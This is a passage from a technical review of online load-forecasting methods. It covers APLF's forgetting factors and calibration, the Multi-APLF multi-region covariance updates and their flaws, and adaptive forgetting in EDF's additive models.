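Errors also persist through the day. If businesses are unusually busy, the recent average is too low at noon and again at 1 p.m., but the recursion uses it each hour as if its error were independent of the last. Suppose that in the example the temperature branch's error stays the same all day, while the load branch's errors are independent from hour to hour. By evening the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.40 GW, but APLF calculates 0.28 GW, so its 95% intervals cover 83% of loads.

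The plug-in bias also distorts the weights. It multiplies the load branch's variance by very roughly 0.04 and the temperature branch's variance by about 0.7 in ordinary weather. The load branch would then get 97% of the weight at noon instead of 64%.

An operator could correct the interval widths by tracking the combined forecast's squared errors separately for each number of hours ahead and using their fading average as the variance. This would account for shared errors, persistence and plug-in bias together, but would not change the weights.

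### What λ = 0.2 means

Each calendar type gets one observation per day of its kind, so the same λ covers different stretches of time on weekdays and weekends.

| | Load branch, λ = 0.2 | Temperature branch, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory length | 1.25 observations | 3.3 observations |
| Weight of newest observation | 80% | 30% |
| Weight of newest two | 96% | 51% |
| Observations needed for 95% of the weight | 2 | 9 |
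| In time, for a weekday type | 2 weekdays | 9 weekdays, or nearly two weeks |
| In time, for a weekend type | 1 weekend | 4½ weekends |

For 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the load branch gives 80% of its weight to Tuesday and 16% to Monday. A Thursday holiday counts as a weekend day, so it doesn't affect Friday's forecast. But the holiday then gets 80% of the load branch's weight on Saturday, and a holiday like Christmas may predict Saturday's load poorly.

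The load branch puts 96% of the weight on two days, so its fitted line passes almost exactly through both points and its slope is very sensitive to noise. If the 8 a.m. loads on those days were 10 and 10.5 GW, an error of 0.2 GW in one of the 9 a.m. loads would change the slope by 0.4.

In practice APLF's slope is much steadier, because APLF resets P after nearly every second observation in this branch. With those 8 a.m. loads and a reset just before the first day, the second day moves the slope only about 5% of the way to the slope of the line through both points. The load branch therefore follows the level of demand within a day or two but adjusts its slope slowly. Without the resets, using λ = 0.2 would make the method much more erratic.

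The shop formula shows roughly how fast demand would have to change for λ = 0.2 to be the best choice. For a single level, (1−λ)²/λ = 3.2 at λ = 0.2, so this value is best when the level typically moves from one observation to the next by 1.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. For λ = 0.7, the movement is about a third of the noise. Loads at the same hour can change a lot from day to day when the weather changes. APLF's indicators don't capture most changes in temperature, so the model has to use yesterday's load as a proxy for today's weather, which favors a short memory.

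Álvarez and colleagues chose APLF's settings on one dataset, kept them for all seven, and take the results as evidence that the method is robust to its settings. But the trial used only one set of values, so nobody can tell from it whether λ = 0.5 would have done better or much worse. In 2025 Zaballa and colleagues set λ to 0.9 in both branches of their multi-region version, a value that gives a weekday type a memory length of two working weeks.

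### The seven-dataset trial

The trial, published in July 2021, compared APLF with 11 other methods on seven public datasets. Two cover large regions, Belgium and New England. Three are medium-sized: one from Dayton, Ohio, and the two from the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions of 2012 and 2014 (GEFCom2012 and GEFCom2014). The last two contain average loads for groups of 400 and 100 buildings in New South Wales.

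Ten of the eleven comparison methods are offline, including linear regression, a support vector machine, a Gaussian process (which treats load as a random smooth function of its inputs) and a deep residual network (a neural network with shortcuts between its layers). The eleventh, AFF, is an online method with an adaptive forgetting factor. It belongs to the family of French load models described in a later section. The table gives each method's MAPE.

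| Dataset | Training data | APLF | Best rival | Deep residual network | AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1 year | 2.3% | 4.0% (Gaussian process) | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| New England | 2 years | 3.9% | 2.3% (residual network) | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| GEFCom2012 | 2 years | 8.1% | 7.6% (residual network) | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| GEFCom2014 | 1 year | 9.6% | 10.6% (Gaussian process) | 19.5% | 15.2% |
| Dayton | 1 year | 5.5% | 5.7% (support vector machine) | 11.3% | 9.6% |
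| 400 buildings | 9 months | 6.3% | 6.8% (Gaussian process) | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| 100 buildings | 9 months | 11.0% | 11.2% (Gaussian process) | 14.7% | 14.6% |

APLF had the lowest MAPE on five of the seven datasets and the lowest or joint lowest RMSE on six. New England was the only dataset where it led on neither measure. Its RMSE there was 0.86 GW, compared with 0.52 GW for the residual network. On GEFCom2012, APLF and the residual network had nearly equal RMSEs, at 2.15 and 2.17 MW respectively.

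APLF clearly beat every rival only on the Belgium dataset. On the others its lead in MAPE was at most one percentage point, and on the 100 buildings it was 0.2 points in a test of about three months. The 400-building example in Álvarez's code has an even shorter test of 65 days, after 300 days of training.

Both of APLF's losses were on the datasets with two years of training data. The residual network did well on those datasets and badly on the three with one year. Much of this difference comes from the network's original design. In *Short-term Load Forecasting with Deep Residual Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) used loads from up to 24 weeks earlier as inputs, so only about 200 days in a one-year record have a complete set. When Álvarez and colleagues varied the length of the training data on GEFCom2012, with 20 runs for each length, APLF's accuracy hardly changed, while the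 offline methods needed long records.

That is a strong argument for using APLF in a new region with a few months of data, but the trial favours the network where an operator has several years of data.

### Pinball loss and calibration

Álvarez and colleagues compared APLF's full forecast distributions only with those from quantile regression and the Gaussian process. APLF had the lowest or joint lowest pinball loss on six datasets. On GEFCom2014, the Gaussian process had a slightly lower loss, at 0.05 MW against 0.06 MW. APLF did less well on calibration.

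| Dataset | APLF | Quantile regression | Gaussian process | Coverage of APLF's 95% interval if it is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 79% |
| New England | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 79% |
| GEFCom2012 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 60% |
| GEFCom2014 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 29% |
| Dayton | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 85% |
| 400 buildings | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 79% |
| 100 buildings | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 75% |

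APLF had the lowest calibration error in Belgium and Dayton, and tied for the lowest in New England. The calibration error of 0.60 listed for quantile regression on GEFCom2014 is probably a misprint for 0.06. Calibration error cannot exceed 0.5 unless the forecast quantiles are out of order, and quantile regression had the same pinball loss as APLF on that dataset.

Calibration errors look smaller than they are. A forecast with the right centre and no width at all would have half of all observations below every quantile, and its calibration error would be only 0.25. If errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, and the stated standard deviation is r times the true one, the calibration error of a forecast that is too narrow is:

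¼ − arctan(r)/π

An error of 0.07 corresponds to r = 0.63, and 0.19 to r = 0.19. The last column of the table converts these ratios into coverage. The coverage figures are only illustrative, because intervals that are too wide or off-centre can produce the same calibration errors. For GEFCom2014, a constant bias of 0.7 standard deviations would also give 0.19. But shared errors and the plug-in bias both make APLF's intervals too narrow, and its calibration curves for three of the datasets showed close to half of all loads below the median forecast, as expected when forecasts are not off-centre. In 2025, Zaballa and colleagues tested APLF on four other collections of data and found calibration errors between 0.14 and 0.18.

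Neural networks can also give calibrated intervals. In 2018 Chen and colleagues estimated their network's uncertainty by switching off random units and repeating the forecast, then adjusted the interval width using a year of validation data. On a North American utility's load, their 90% intervals covered 90.0% of observations and their 95% intervals covered 94.2%.

### Rivals fitted once

Although the offline methods were never refitted during the trial, the Gaussian process's MAPE was within about 10% of APLF's on five of the seven datasets. Refitting it once a month might have closed some of those gaps.

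Results for the residual network suggest that refitting can reduce its error. Chen and colleagues trained it on New England data up to the end of 2005 and got a MAPE of 1.4% for 2006. After retraining on 2004 to 2009, they got 1.5% for 2010 and 1.6% for 2011. The same kind of network, fitted once, had a MAPE of 2.3% in the 2021 trial. The comparison is loose because the test years and the amounts of training data differ. Both sets of results use recorded temperatures, but this probably helped Chen's network only a little, since adding random errors of about 1°F raised its MAPE for 2006 by less than 0.02 percentage points.

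AFF is a fairer comparison because it also updates as data arrive, and APLF beat it on every dataset. This result supports APLF as a whole but does not show which part of it helps, because the trial included no version with only the load branch or only the temperature branch. The trial also left out a plain average of recent loads at the same hour, which can be hard to beat a day ahead. Schimek cites a study of households in which sampling from past loads at the same time of day did about as well as advanced methods over 24 hours.

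APLF's practical advantage is that it needs little computation. It keeps 336 coefficients and standard deviations, plus a small matrix and a total weight for each regression, and updates them with a few multiplications. Chen and colleagues needed up to eight hours on a laptop to train five networks on three years of data. An operator could repeat that training every weekend, so APLF still needs to be compared with a network refitted weekly.

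## Several regions at once: updating correlations between loads

Multi-APLF, which Zaballa and colleagues published in December 2025, forecasts the loads of several regions jointly. It replaces APLF's single load with a vector of loads and its variance with a covariance matrix. The diagonal of this matrix holds each region's variance, and the other entries hold the covariances, each of which is the correlation between two regions' errors times their two standard deviations. An operator responsible for eight regions needs these covariances to calculate a sound variance for total demand, because that variance depends on whether the regions' errors tend to occur together. Running APLF separately for each region would give only the eight means and variances.

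The correlations need updating too. In Australian data, Zaballa and colleagues found that New South Wales and Tasmania had similar consumption patterns, while South Australia's were very different, and that these similarities often changed over time.

### Correlation and total demand

Suppose the forecasts for two regions, North and South, have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 GW. If their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is:

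0.3² + 0.4² + 2ρ × 0.3 × 0.4

| Correlation | Standard deviation of total (GW) | Coverage of a 95% interval that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 99% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 84% |

Correlations matter more as the number of regions grows, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of regions. With eight regions of equal variance v and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the total is 8v(1 + 7ρ). A correlation of 0.3 makes the standard deviation of the total 76% larger than under independence.

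### The updates

Multi-APLF keeps APLF's 48 calendar types and two branches. The load branch's features are now a constant and the previous hour's load in every region, so each region's forecast can use the other regions' loads. With eight regions, there are nine features. The temperature branch uses the weather features of all eight regions.

Every region has its own coefficients η, but they all share the same features u and therefore the same matrix P. When new loads arrive, the updates are:

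- each region's η becomes η + Pu × e/(λ + h), where e is that region's forecast error
- the covariance matrix Σ becomes (λγΣ + εε′)/(λγ + 1)

Here ε is the vector of residuals after updating, and the entry of εε′ for two regions is the product of their residuals. If both loads are above their updated means, or both are below, the product is positive and adds to the covariance estimate.

Suppose North and South have the standard deviations above and a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 0.06. In the long run with λ = 0.9, residuals of 0.6 and 0.8 GW change the covariance to 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.102, and the correlation rises to 0.65. If the second residual is −0.8 GW instead, the correlation falls to 0.04. One day with large residuals in both regions can therefore create or remove most of an estimated correlation.

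The coefficient update is the same as fitting each region separately with the shared features, so the covariances affect the mean forecasts only when Multi-APLF combines its branches. It combines them with APLF's formula, using matrices in place of variances. In the noon example from the previous section, the load branch forecasts 10.2 GW and the temperature branch 10.6 GW. Suppose both branches forecast 5 GW for a second region, with the same standard deviations as in the first. If the load-branch errors of the two regions have a covariance of 0.06 and the temperature-branch errors are uncorrelated, the combined forecasts are 10.33 and 5.07 GW. The second region's forecast rises even though its branches agree, because the load branch has probably underforecast both regions.

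### How much there is to estimate

The table counts the numbers that each approach must estimate for eight regions.

| | Eight separate APLF models | Multi-APLF |
|---|---|---|
| Load-branch coefficients | 16 | 72 |
| Temperature-branch coefficients | 24 | 192 |
| Variances | 16 | 16 |
| Covariances | 0 | 56 |
| Total for one calendar type | 56 | 336 |
| Total for 48 calendar types | 2,688 | 16,128 |

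Multi-APLF estimates six times as many numbers from the same loads. After 30 days of data, a weekend type has only eight or nine observations for estimating nine coefficients in each region's load branch, so the starting values still affect the estimates.

The temperature branch also has redundant features. If each region contributes APLF's three weather features, one of which is the constant 1, the 24 features include eight copies of that constant. The matrix H is then never invertible, although the proof of the update assumes it is. Starting from P = I keeps this from affecting the forecasts, because the eight copies share the constant term's weight. But part of P grows by a factor of 1/λ at every update, and with λ = 0.9 some entries reach hundreds of billions after a year of weekdays. APLF resets P when its diagonal sums to more than 10, but that limit would have to be higher here, since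 the diagonal of a 24-by-24 identity matrix already sums to 24.

### Setting small correlations to zero

With little data, unrelated regions can appear correlated by chance. Zaballa and colleagues therefore set a covariance to zero whenever the estimated correlation is between −0.1 and 0.1.

Doing only this can produce an invalid covariance matrix. A valid one must be positive definite, which means that every weighted combination of the loads has a positive variance. Suppose the loads in three regions each have a variance of 1, with correlations of 0.73 between North and Central, 0.73 between Central and South, and 0.09 between North and South. If the program replaces 0.09 with zero, the variance of North − 1.4 × Central + South becomes −0.13.

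To keep the matrix valid, Zaballa and colleagues add a correction of the form vv′ for each pair they remove. The vector v is zero except in the positions of the two regions, where each entry has the size of the square root of the covariance's absolute value. In the example, adding vv′ to the original matrix cancels the covariance of 0.09 and raises the variances of North and South to 1.09. The result is always positive definite because vv′ never lowers the variance of any combination. The published recipe gives the two entries of v opposite signs, which works for positive covariances. For a negative covariance, the entries need the same sign, or the correction doubles the covariance instead of removing it.

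When the covariance is positive, the correction doesn't change the variance of total demand, because it lowers the covariance terms in the total by 0.18 and raises the sum of the two variances by 0.18. It does widen the intervals for the individual regions. If all seven of a region's correlations are just under 0.1 and the variances are equal, that region's variance rises by 70% and its intervals widen by 30%. When the covariance is negative, removing it widens the interval for total demand as well.

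The threshold is low for such a short memory. With λ = 0.9, the estimated correlation between two unrelated series of errors has a standard error of about 0.23, so about two-thirds of such estimates lie outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1 and the rule keeps them. A threshold of 0.45 would remove about 95% of these chance correlations, but also many real ones.

### The missing term in the covariance theorem

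Theorem 1 of the Multi-APLF paper gives the maximum-likelihood coefficients when H has an inverse, but it does not give the maximum-likelihood variance, as the earlier one-level example showed.

The proof begins correctly, with γΣ equal to the weighted sum of the products of residuals, all calculated with the newest coefficients. The next line splits this sum into a term for the new observation and terms for the older ones, but it calculates the older residuals with the previous coefficients. It therefore leaves out the amount by which the new coefficients fit the older loads worse.

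For a single region, the theorem's term for the new load is ε², or λ²e²/(λ + h)². The exact term, derived for APLF, is eε, or λe²/(λ + h). The theorem's term is therefore the exact term multiplied by λ/(λ + h), which is less than 1. Each update adds too little to the variance and carries forward the shortfall from earlier updates, so the result is always below the maximum-likelihood variance.

With several regions, the exact term is the matrix eε′, whose entries are each region's forecast error times each region's residual. All regions share the same h, so the theorem's formula shrinks every entry of the new term by the same factor. This makes the variances too small but leaves the correlations roughly right.

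The gap grows with the number of coefficients, K. The factor λ/(λ + h) equals 1 − g, the share of the error that remains after an update. The table uses the factor's geometric average, λᴷ, as a rough typical value, with λ = 0.9 (a memory length of ten observations). The coverage figures apply to the load branch on its own.

| Load-branch coefficients per region | Theorem's variance as a share of the exact one | Coverage of 95% interval, exact update | Coverage, theorem's update |
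|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one region) | 81% | 92% | 89% |
| 6 (five regions) | 53% | 85% | 70% |
| 9 (eight regions) | 39% | 78% | 55% |

With nine coefficients, even the exact update gives intervals that are much too narrow, because its variance is still a plug-in estimate. Replacing ε with e throughout, so that the new term is ee′, would correct both faults on average, as with one region.

*Multi-task Online Learning for Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (Zaballa, Álvarez and Mazuelas, 2025), the conference version of the method, has the same covariance update. It also gives APLF's one-region variance update with ε², which matches Álvarez's Python code, whereas the paper by Álvarez and colleagues has eε.

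This doesn't establish how narrow the intervals were in the experiments. Multi-APLF's algorithm listing has the same ordering mistake as APLF's, which shortens the steps in the coefficients and enlarges the variance term. With nine coefficients and a typical g of 61%, the listing adds 0.35e² to the variance total, compared with 0.15e² in the theorem and 0.39e² in the exact update. If the experiments followed the listing, the ordering mistake largely offset the theorem's underestimate of the variance term.

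### Accuracy against APLF and other methods

Zaballa and colleagues tested Multi-APLF on eight regions from the 2017 Global Energy Forecasting Competition (GEFCom2017), eight zones of New England in 2022, eight regions of the US grid operator PJM in 2023, and five Australian regions. They used the same forecasting schedule as in the APLF trial and set λ = 0.9 in both branches of Multi-APLF. The table gives the average MAPE over the regions in each dataset.

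| Method | GEFCom2017 | New England | PJM | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-APLF | 4.61% | 7.69% | 5.43% | 4.51% |
| APLF | 5.08% | 8.33% | 5.77% | 4.70% |
| N-HiTS (neural network) | 6.48% | 9.34% | 6.64% | 5.65% |
| Multi-task Gaussian process | 6.38% | 10.70% | 7.42% | 8.54% |
| Vector autoregression | 6.70% | 10.42% | 9.99% | 8.38% |
| Linear regression | 9.83% | 16.53% | 8.62% | 9.77% |

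(The Gaussian process's eight regional figures for GEFCom2017 average 6.02%, so 6.38% is probably a misprint.)

Multi-APLF had a lower MAPE than APLF in all 29 regions. The reduction ranged from 1% in one PJM region to 14% in one New England zone. The average reduction was largest on GEFCom2017, at 9%, and smallest in Australia, at 4%. This consistency is impressive, although neighbouring regions share weather and holidays, so the results are weaker evidence than 29 independent wins would be.

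The wide margins over the other four methods mean much less. Zaballa and colleagues trained those methods on the first 30 days of each dataset and never refitted them, so models trained on one month had to forecast every other season. They chose 30 days because of the Gaussian process, whose training time grows with the cube of the amount of data. The other three methods have no such limit, and a neural network would normally be trained on far more data. The paper's illustration of linear regression for eight regions has 736 inputs for each forecast, more than the 720 hours in 30 days, so least squares could not determine its coefficients from that month. The version in the trial used different inputs, but the example shows how poorly a month of data suits such a model.

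The conference trial included a slightly fairer test, in which the Gaussian process was also refitted every six months. Refitting lowered its MAPE on GEFCom2017 from 6.22% to 5.92%, still well above Multi-APLF's 4.18%, but did not help in New England. Two fits a year are too few to track seasonal changes, so a comparison with monthly or weekly refits is still missing.

APLF is the only competing method that updates as data arrive, but Multi-APLF may differ from it in two ways. Multi-APLF shares information between regions, and it also has a longer memory if APLF ran with the λ values of 0.2 and 0.7 from its original paper. Running APLF with λ = 0.9 would separate the two effects.

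Some evidence suggests that the choice of λ matters as much as the sharing. In the conference trial, Zaballa and colleagues used a λ of 0.8 for the load branch and 0.7 for the temperature branch, and Multi-APLF's MAPE was 4.18% on GEFCom2017 and 7.10% in New England. In the later trial, it was 4.61% and 7.69%. The two trials may have tested different periods, especially in New England. But if they used the same GEFCom2017 data, the shorter memory reduced the error by another 9%, as much as the whole gain over APLF. A longer memory would then be unlikely to explain that gain.

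Sharing information did little to improve forecasts for individual homes. On five homes in Massachusetts, the conference version had a slightly lower RMSE than the Gaussian process refitted every six months, but a higher MAPE (83.2% compared with 78.9%). A home's load is often close to zero, which inflates percentage errors, and one household's habits are little help in predicting another's.

### Probabilistic forecasts of the total

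Zaballa and colleagues scored the forecast distributions for the sum of the regions, which is where correlations should help most.

| Dataset | CRPS: APLF | CRPS: Gaussian process | CRPS: Multi-APLF | Calibration error: APLF | Calibration error: Gaussian process | Calibration error: Multi-APLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2017 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| New England | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
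| PJM | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Australia | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Multi-APLF's CRPS was 9% to 26% lower than APLF's. The paper gives no units for CRPS, and the values for PJM and Australia look too small to be in gigawatts for the total, so only comparisons within a row are safe. In Australia the Gaussian process matched Multi-APLF's calibration error, but its forecasts were much less useful because its CRPS was more than twice as high.

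A calibration error of 0.11 to 0.13 is still large. If the forecasts are centred correctly but too narrow, a 95% interval for total demand covers only 56% to 64% of loads. The corresponding range for APLF is 34% to 52%. APLF estimates no correlations, so its variances are added as if the regions were independent, which could explain much of this difference. With eight equal regions and an average correlation of 0.4, the true standard deviation of the total is almost twice what independence implies.

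If Multi-APLF's intervals are still too narrow, possible causes include the plug-in variance, the missing term, and errors shared between the two branches, which Multi-APLF, like APLF, treats as independent. The trial had no version with the exact covariance update or with ee′, so it can't show how much each fault contributes.

### Late data and more groups

Meter readings often reach the operator late. Zaballa and colleagues repeated the forecasts for GEFCom2017, New England and PJM with load data delayed by 1 to 23 hours. In New England, the error rose only from 8.4% to 8.8% as the delay grew, and it stayed below the 9.34% error of the best offline method without any delay.

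One would expect a small increase. The latest load mainly helps with the first few hours of a day-ahead forecast, and with a memory of ten observations, day-old coefficients are nearly as good as current ones. However, the 8.4% error is already higher than the 7.69% in the main results. Either the first hour of delay raises the error more than the next 22 together, or the two experiments measure the error differently. In either case, Multi-APLF with delayed data did no better in New England than APLF with current data, which had an error of 8.33%.

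In the last experiment, Zaballa and colleagues put 400 buildings in New South Wales into random groups of ten and measured errors over three months. The errors fell as the researchers added groups. With all 40 groups, the load branch would have 41 coefficients per group, too many for a memory of ten observations to determine reliably. The starting matrix P = I probably helps by holding the coefficients near zero, but its influence fades with every update, and three months is too short to tell whether the benefit lasts.

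## French load models with a forgetting factor that adjusts itself

APLF and Multi-APLF keep the same λ throughout. In *Adaptive Learning of Smoothing Functions*, Ba, Sinn and colleagues (2012) adjusted λ in response to forecast errors as they came in. They fitted an additive model, a type of regression, to load data from Électricité de France (EDF), the main French electricity provider.

An additive model forecasts load as a sum of curves, each depending on one or two inputs, such as temperature or the time of year. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) say in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* that these models are EDF's lead forecasting tool because they are flexible, simple and quick to fit.

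### How a curve becomes a regression

Suppose the mean load in GW at a temperature of T°C is:

80 − 2T + 2(T − 15)₊

The last bracket is the number of degrees above 15°C, or zero on colder days. The curve falls from 70 GW at 5°C to 50 GW at 15°C and is flat after that. If the last coefficient increases from 2 to 2.5, perhaps because of new air conditioners, load rises by 0.5 GW for each degree above 15°C, and the curve below 15°C doesn't change.

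Although the curve bends, the formula is linear in its three coefficients. Its basis functions 1, T and (T − 15)₊ are known, so they can serve as the features u of an ordinary regression. Recursive least squares then updates the curve by updating the coefficients.

Real models use smoother pieces. *(Adaptive) GAMs* (Goude, 2024) describes several kinds, including B-splines, which are zero outside a short range of the input, and cyclic splines, whose ends meet so that 31 December runs smoothly into 1 January. An offline fit also adds a penalty for roughness to the sum of squares. If the recursion starts from such a fit, the penalty fades along with the old data, so eventually nothing keeps the curves smooth.

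### What updating achieved on French load

Ba and colleagues tested their method on five years of EDF load data and found that it tracked changes better and forecast more accurately than the best methods of the time. The method did much worse in the 2021 trial of APLF, where it was called AFF, but the training data there covered at most two years, which is little for curves that describe a whole year.

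Wijaya, Sinn and Chen used the same coefficient updates with a constant λ in *Forecasting Uncertainty in Electricity Demand* (2015). They set the memory length to one year of hourly observations, which gives λ = 0.9998858. A memory of a few days would suit a single level, but a curve for the time of year must still reflect last winter's data when the next winter begins.

They trained an additive model on French load from 2003 and 2004, then made day-ahead forecasts for the following eight years. The percentage error stayed low throughout when the model was updated, but without updates it started at about the same level and kept rising. The comparison is again with a model fitted once, so it shows that French load drifts but not how much a yearly refit would have helped.

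Wijaya and colleagues estimated the variance by fitting a second additive model to the squared residuals. Over the eight years, their 90% intervals covered only 84.7% of loads. They corrected this by raising the target whenever past coverage was too low, which brought coverage to 89.8%. The correction is crude. If coverage so far is 89%, their formula gives a target of 109%, which they cap at 99.99%, and the interval extends 3.9 standard deviations each way. At 91%, the target drops to 71% and the interval extends only 1.1 standard deviations. Coverage can therefore be right over eight years even though the interval is much too wide or much too narrow on most days.

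### Following the gradient

The best constant λ depends on the speed of drift, which changes over time. Ba and colleagues adjust λ after each observation, using the gradient of the forecast errors.

The derivation starts with ψ, the derivative of the coefficients η with respect to λ. A slightly higher λ would have changed the mean forecast u′η in proportion to u′ψ, and the forecast error e in proportion to −u′ψ. The derivative of ½e² is therefore −e × u′ψ. To reduce the squared error, λ must move in the opposite direction:

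λ becomes λ + a × e × u′ψ

Here a is the learning rate, a small positive number. The vector ψ needs its own recursion, which comes from differentiating the updates of η and P. Let k be the vector Pu/(λ + h) from the coefficient update, and D the derivative of P with respect to λ. After each observation:

- D becomes ((I − ku′)D(I − uk′) + kk′ − P)/λ, using the updated P
- ψ becomes (I − ku′)ψ + Du × e, using the updated D

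The forecaster now maintains two matrices instead of one, which roughly doubles the work.

For a single level in the long run, D is −1 and the second line reduces to replacing ψ with λψ − e, so ψ is minus a fading sum of past errors. λ falls if the latest error has the same sign as that sum and rises if it has the opposite sign. This is because a forecast that is too low week after week puts too much weight on old data, while one that keeps overcorrecting puts too little. At the best constant λ for the shop's product, errors in different weeks are uncorrelated, so λ has no tendency to rise or fall.

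The table applies the rule to two events in the shop's sales, with λ = 0.9 and a = 0.00001. Sales either rise by 30 boxes and stay at the new level, or exceed their usual level by 60 boxes for one week. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no other noise, and the errors are calculated as if λ stayed at 0.9.

| Week | Error after a lasting jump | Change in λ | Error after a one-week outlier | Change in λ |
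|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 27.0 | −0.008 | −6.0 | +0.004 |
| 3 | 24.3 | −0.013 | −5.4 | +0.003 |
| 4 | 21.9 | −0.016 | −4.9 | +0.002 |
| 5 | 19.7 | −0.017 | −4.4 | +0.001 |

The signs are right in both cases, but the response to the jump is slow. After five weeks λ has fallen only to about 0.85, and by then a constant λ of 0.9 would have removed 41% of the bias.

A higher learning rate speeds this up but also makes λ fluctuate more in normal times. Ba and colleagues studied how high the rate can safely go using Lyapunov theory, a standard way to prove that a system stays stable. The right learning rate also depends on the units. Switching from GW to MW multiplies the gradient by a million, so a rate that works in GW can push λ far outside the range from 0 to 1 in MW.

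### Mistaking an outlier for a change

With noise, λ can fall even in the first week, because the fading sum is typically about 24 boxes above or below zero. If the sum has the same sign as a 60-box outlier, λ falls by 0.014 that week, about as much as in the third week of a real jump.

Two outliers in a row cause more trouble. Suppose a promotion adds 60 boxes in each of two weeks. The errors are 60 and 54, and λ falls by 0.032 in the second week. Sales then return to normal, the errors change sign, and λ takes about five weeks to recover. In load forecasting, a strike or a few days of faulty meter readings would look the same. *Turning Multipath into Positioning Information* similarly notes that isolated errors in a radio map suggest outliers and persistent errors suggest an outdated map, but a systematic sensor fault can produce either pattern.

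Fortescue, Kershenbaum and Ydstie proposed a faster rule in 1981. It keeps the weighted sum of squared residuals, S, at a constant value S₀. Since each update turns S into λS + eε, this requires:

λ = 1 − eε/S₀

The forecaster sets S₀ to the noise variance times the desired memory length, which is 100 × 10 = 1,000 for the shop. If the mean moves by about 10% of each error, eε is about 0.9e². An error of 10 boxes then gives λ = 0.91, an error of 20 gives 0.64, and an error of 30 gives 0.19. Errors above 33 would make λ negative, so the rule also needs a lower limit on λ.

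This rule reacts in the first week of a jump, but it uses only the size of the error, so it reacts to an outlier the same way. Even without outliers, noise produces an error of 20 boxes about every four months.

The damage also lasts, because no later value of λ can restore the weight that earlier sales have lost. Madsen shows that the recursion still works when λ varies, provided that each new λ multiplies all earlier weights. The weight of an old observation is then the product of every λ since. If one outlier sets λ to 0.19, all earlier sales keep only 19% of their weight. The total weight drops from 10 to 2.9, and next week's sales get 28% of the total weight instead of 10%, although the underlying mean has not moved.

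A variable λ works best when changes are sudden and real. Lai and Bernstein (2024) simulated a mass on a spring with occasional collisions that the model did not include. A robust version of variable forgetting improved their estimates of the mass's motion.

Forecasters have been less enthusiastic. Sadiki and Slock, writing about signal processing, called the existing automatic methods "not totally satisfactory" and said that people rarely used them. Obst and colleagues wrote in 2020 that estimating the forgetting factor online causes computational problems and can make the model unstable, and cited the 2012 paper. Goude repeated the warning in 2024. It carries some weight because Goude is a co-author of all three works. (The next section covers an alternative, running several forgetting factors in parallel.)

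### Coefficients that get no data

A constant λ has a different weakness in regressions with features that are often zero. During a mild autumn, a hot-day indicator or a B-spline for temperatures above 30°C stays at zero for months. The observations contain no information about its coefficient, but the recursion still discounts the old information. The feature's entry in P soon grows by a factor of very nearly 1/λ at every update, which engineers call windup. With λ = 0.9, 60 such updates multiply the entry by 556.

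Consider the 3 p.m. load on weekdays, with a constant, a hot-day indicator and λ = 0.9. Let b be the total weight that past hot days still have. Working through the matrices for a hot day gives h = 1/b, and the share of the error that the update corrects is:

g = 1/(1 + λb)

The whole correction goes to the hot-day coefficient. Suppose b is 5.2 after seven hot weekdays in a row, and the estimated effect of heat is 3 GW. Ordinary weather follows, then one hot day when the load happens to be 2 GW above the forecast.

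| Ordinary weekdays since the hot spell | Weight b of past hot days | h | Share of error corrected | New estimate of the effect of heat (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 18% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 38% | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 64% | 4.3 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 83% | 4.7 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 107 | 99% | 5.0 |

After 60 ordinary weekdays, one hot afternoon completely overrides the data from the seven earlier ones. If the 2 GW was due to chance, the forecast for the next hot day will be 2 GW too high.

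The large step follows correctly from the exponential weights, which leave the old hot days with almost no influence. But the weights fade with time even when there is no reason to think that the effect of heat has changed.

Lai and Bernstein show that many forgetting methods are special cases of the Kalman filter, each with its own assumption about how the coefficients move. Dividing P by λ is the same as adding (1/λ − 1)P, which is 11% of P when λ = 0.9. In effect, ordinary forgetting assumes that the least certain coefficients move the most. Their uncertainty therefore grows exponentially, whereas it would grow linearly if the coefficients moved in steps of constant size.

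Windup also makes intervals that use P far too wide. A common formula for the forecast variance, σ²(1 + h), allows for uncertain coefficients. Right after the hot spell, this formula widens the interval for a hot day by 9%, but after 60 ordinary weekdays it makes the interval about ten times as wide. APLF's plug-in variance doesn't widen the interval at all, which is the opposite error.

The problem is well known in robotics and control, where models often use local basis functions. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) shows that P stays bounded without forgetting but grows without limit when λ is below 1 and the system stays far from the centres of some basis functions. *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors* (2026) also lists P in ordinary recursive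 least squares as unbounded when the features carry no new information.

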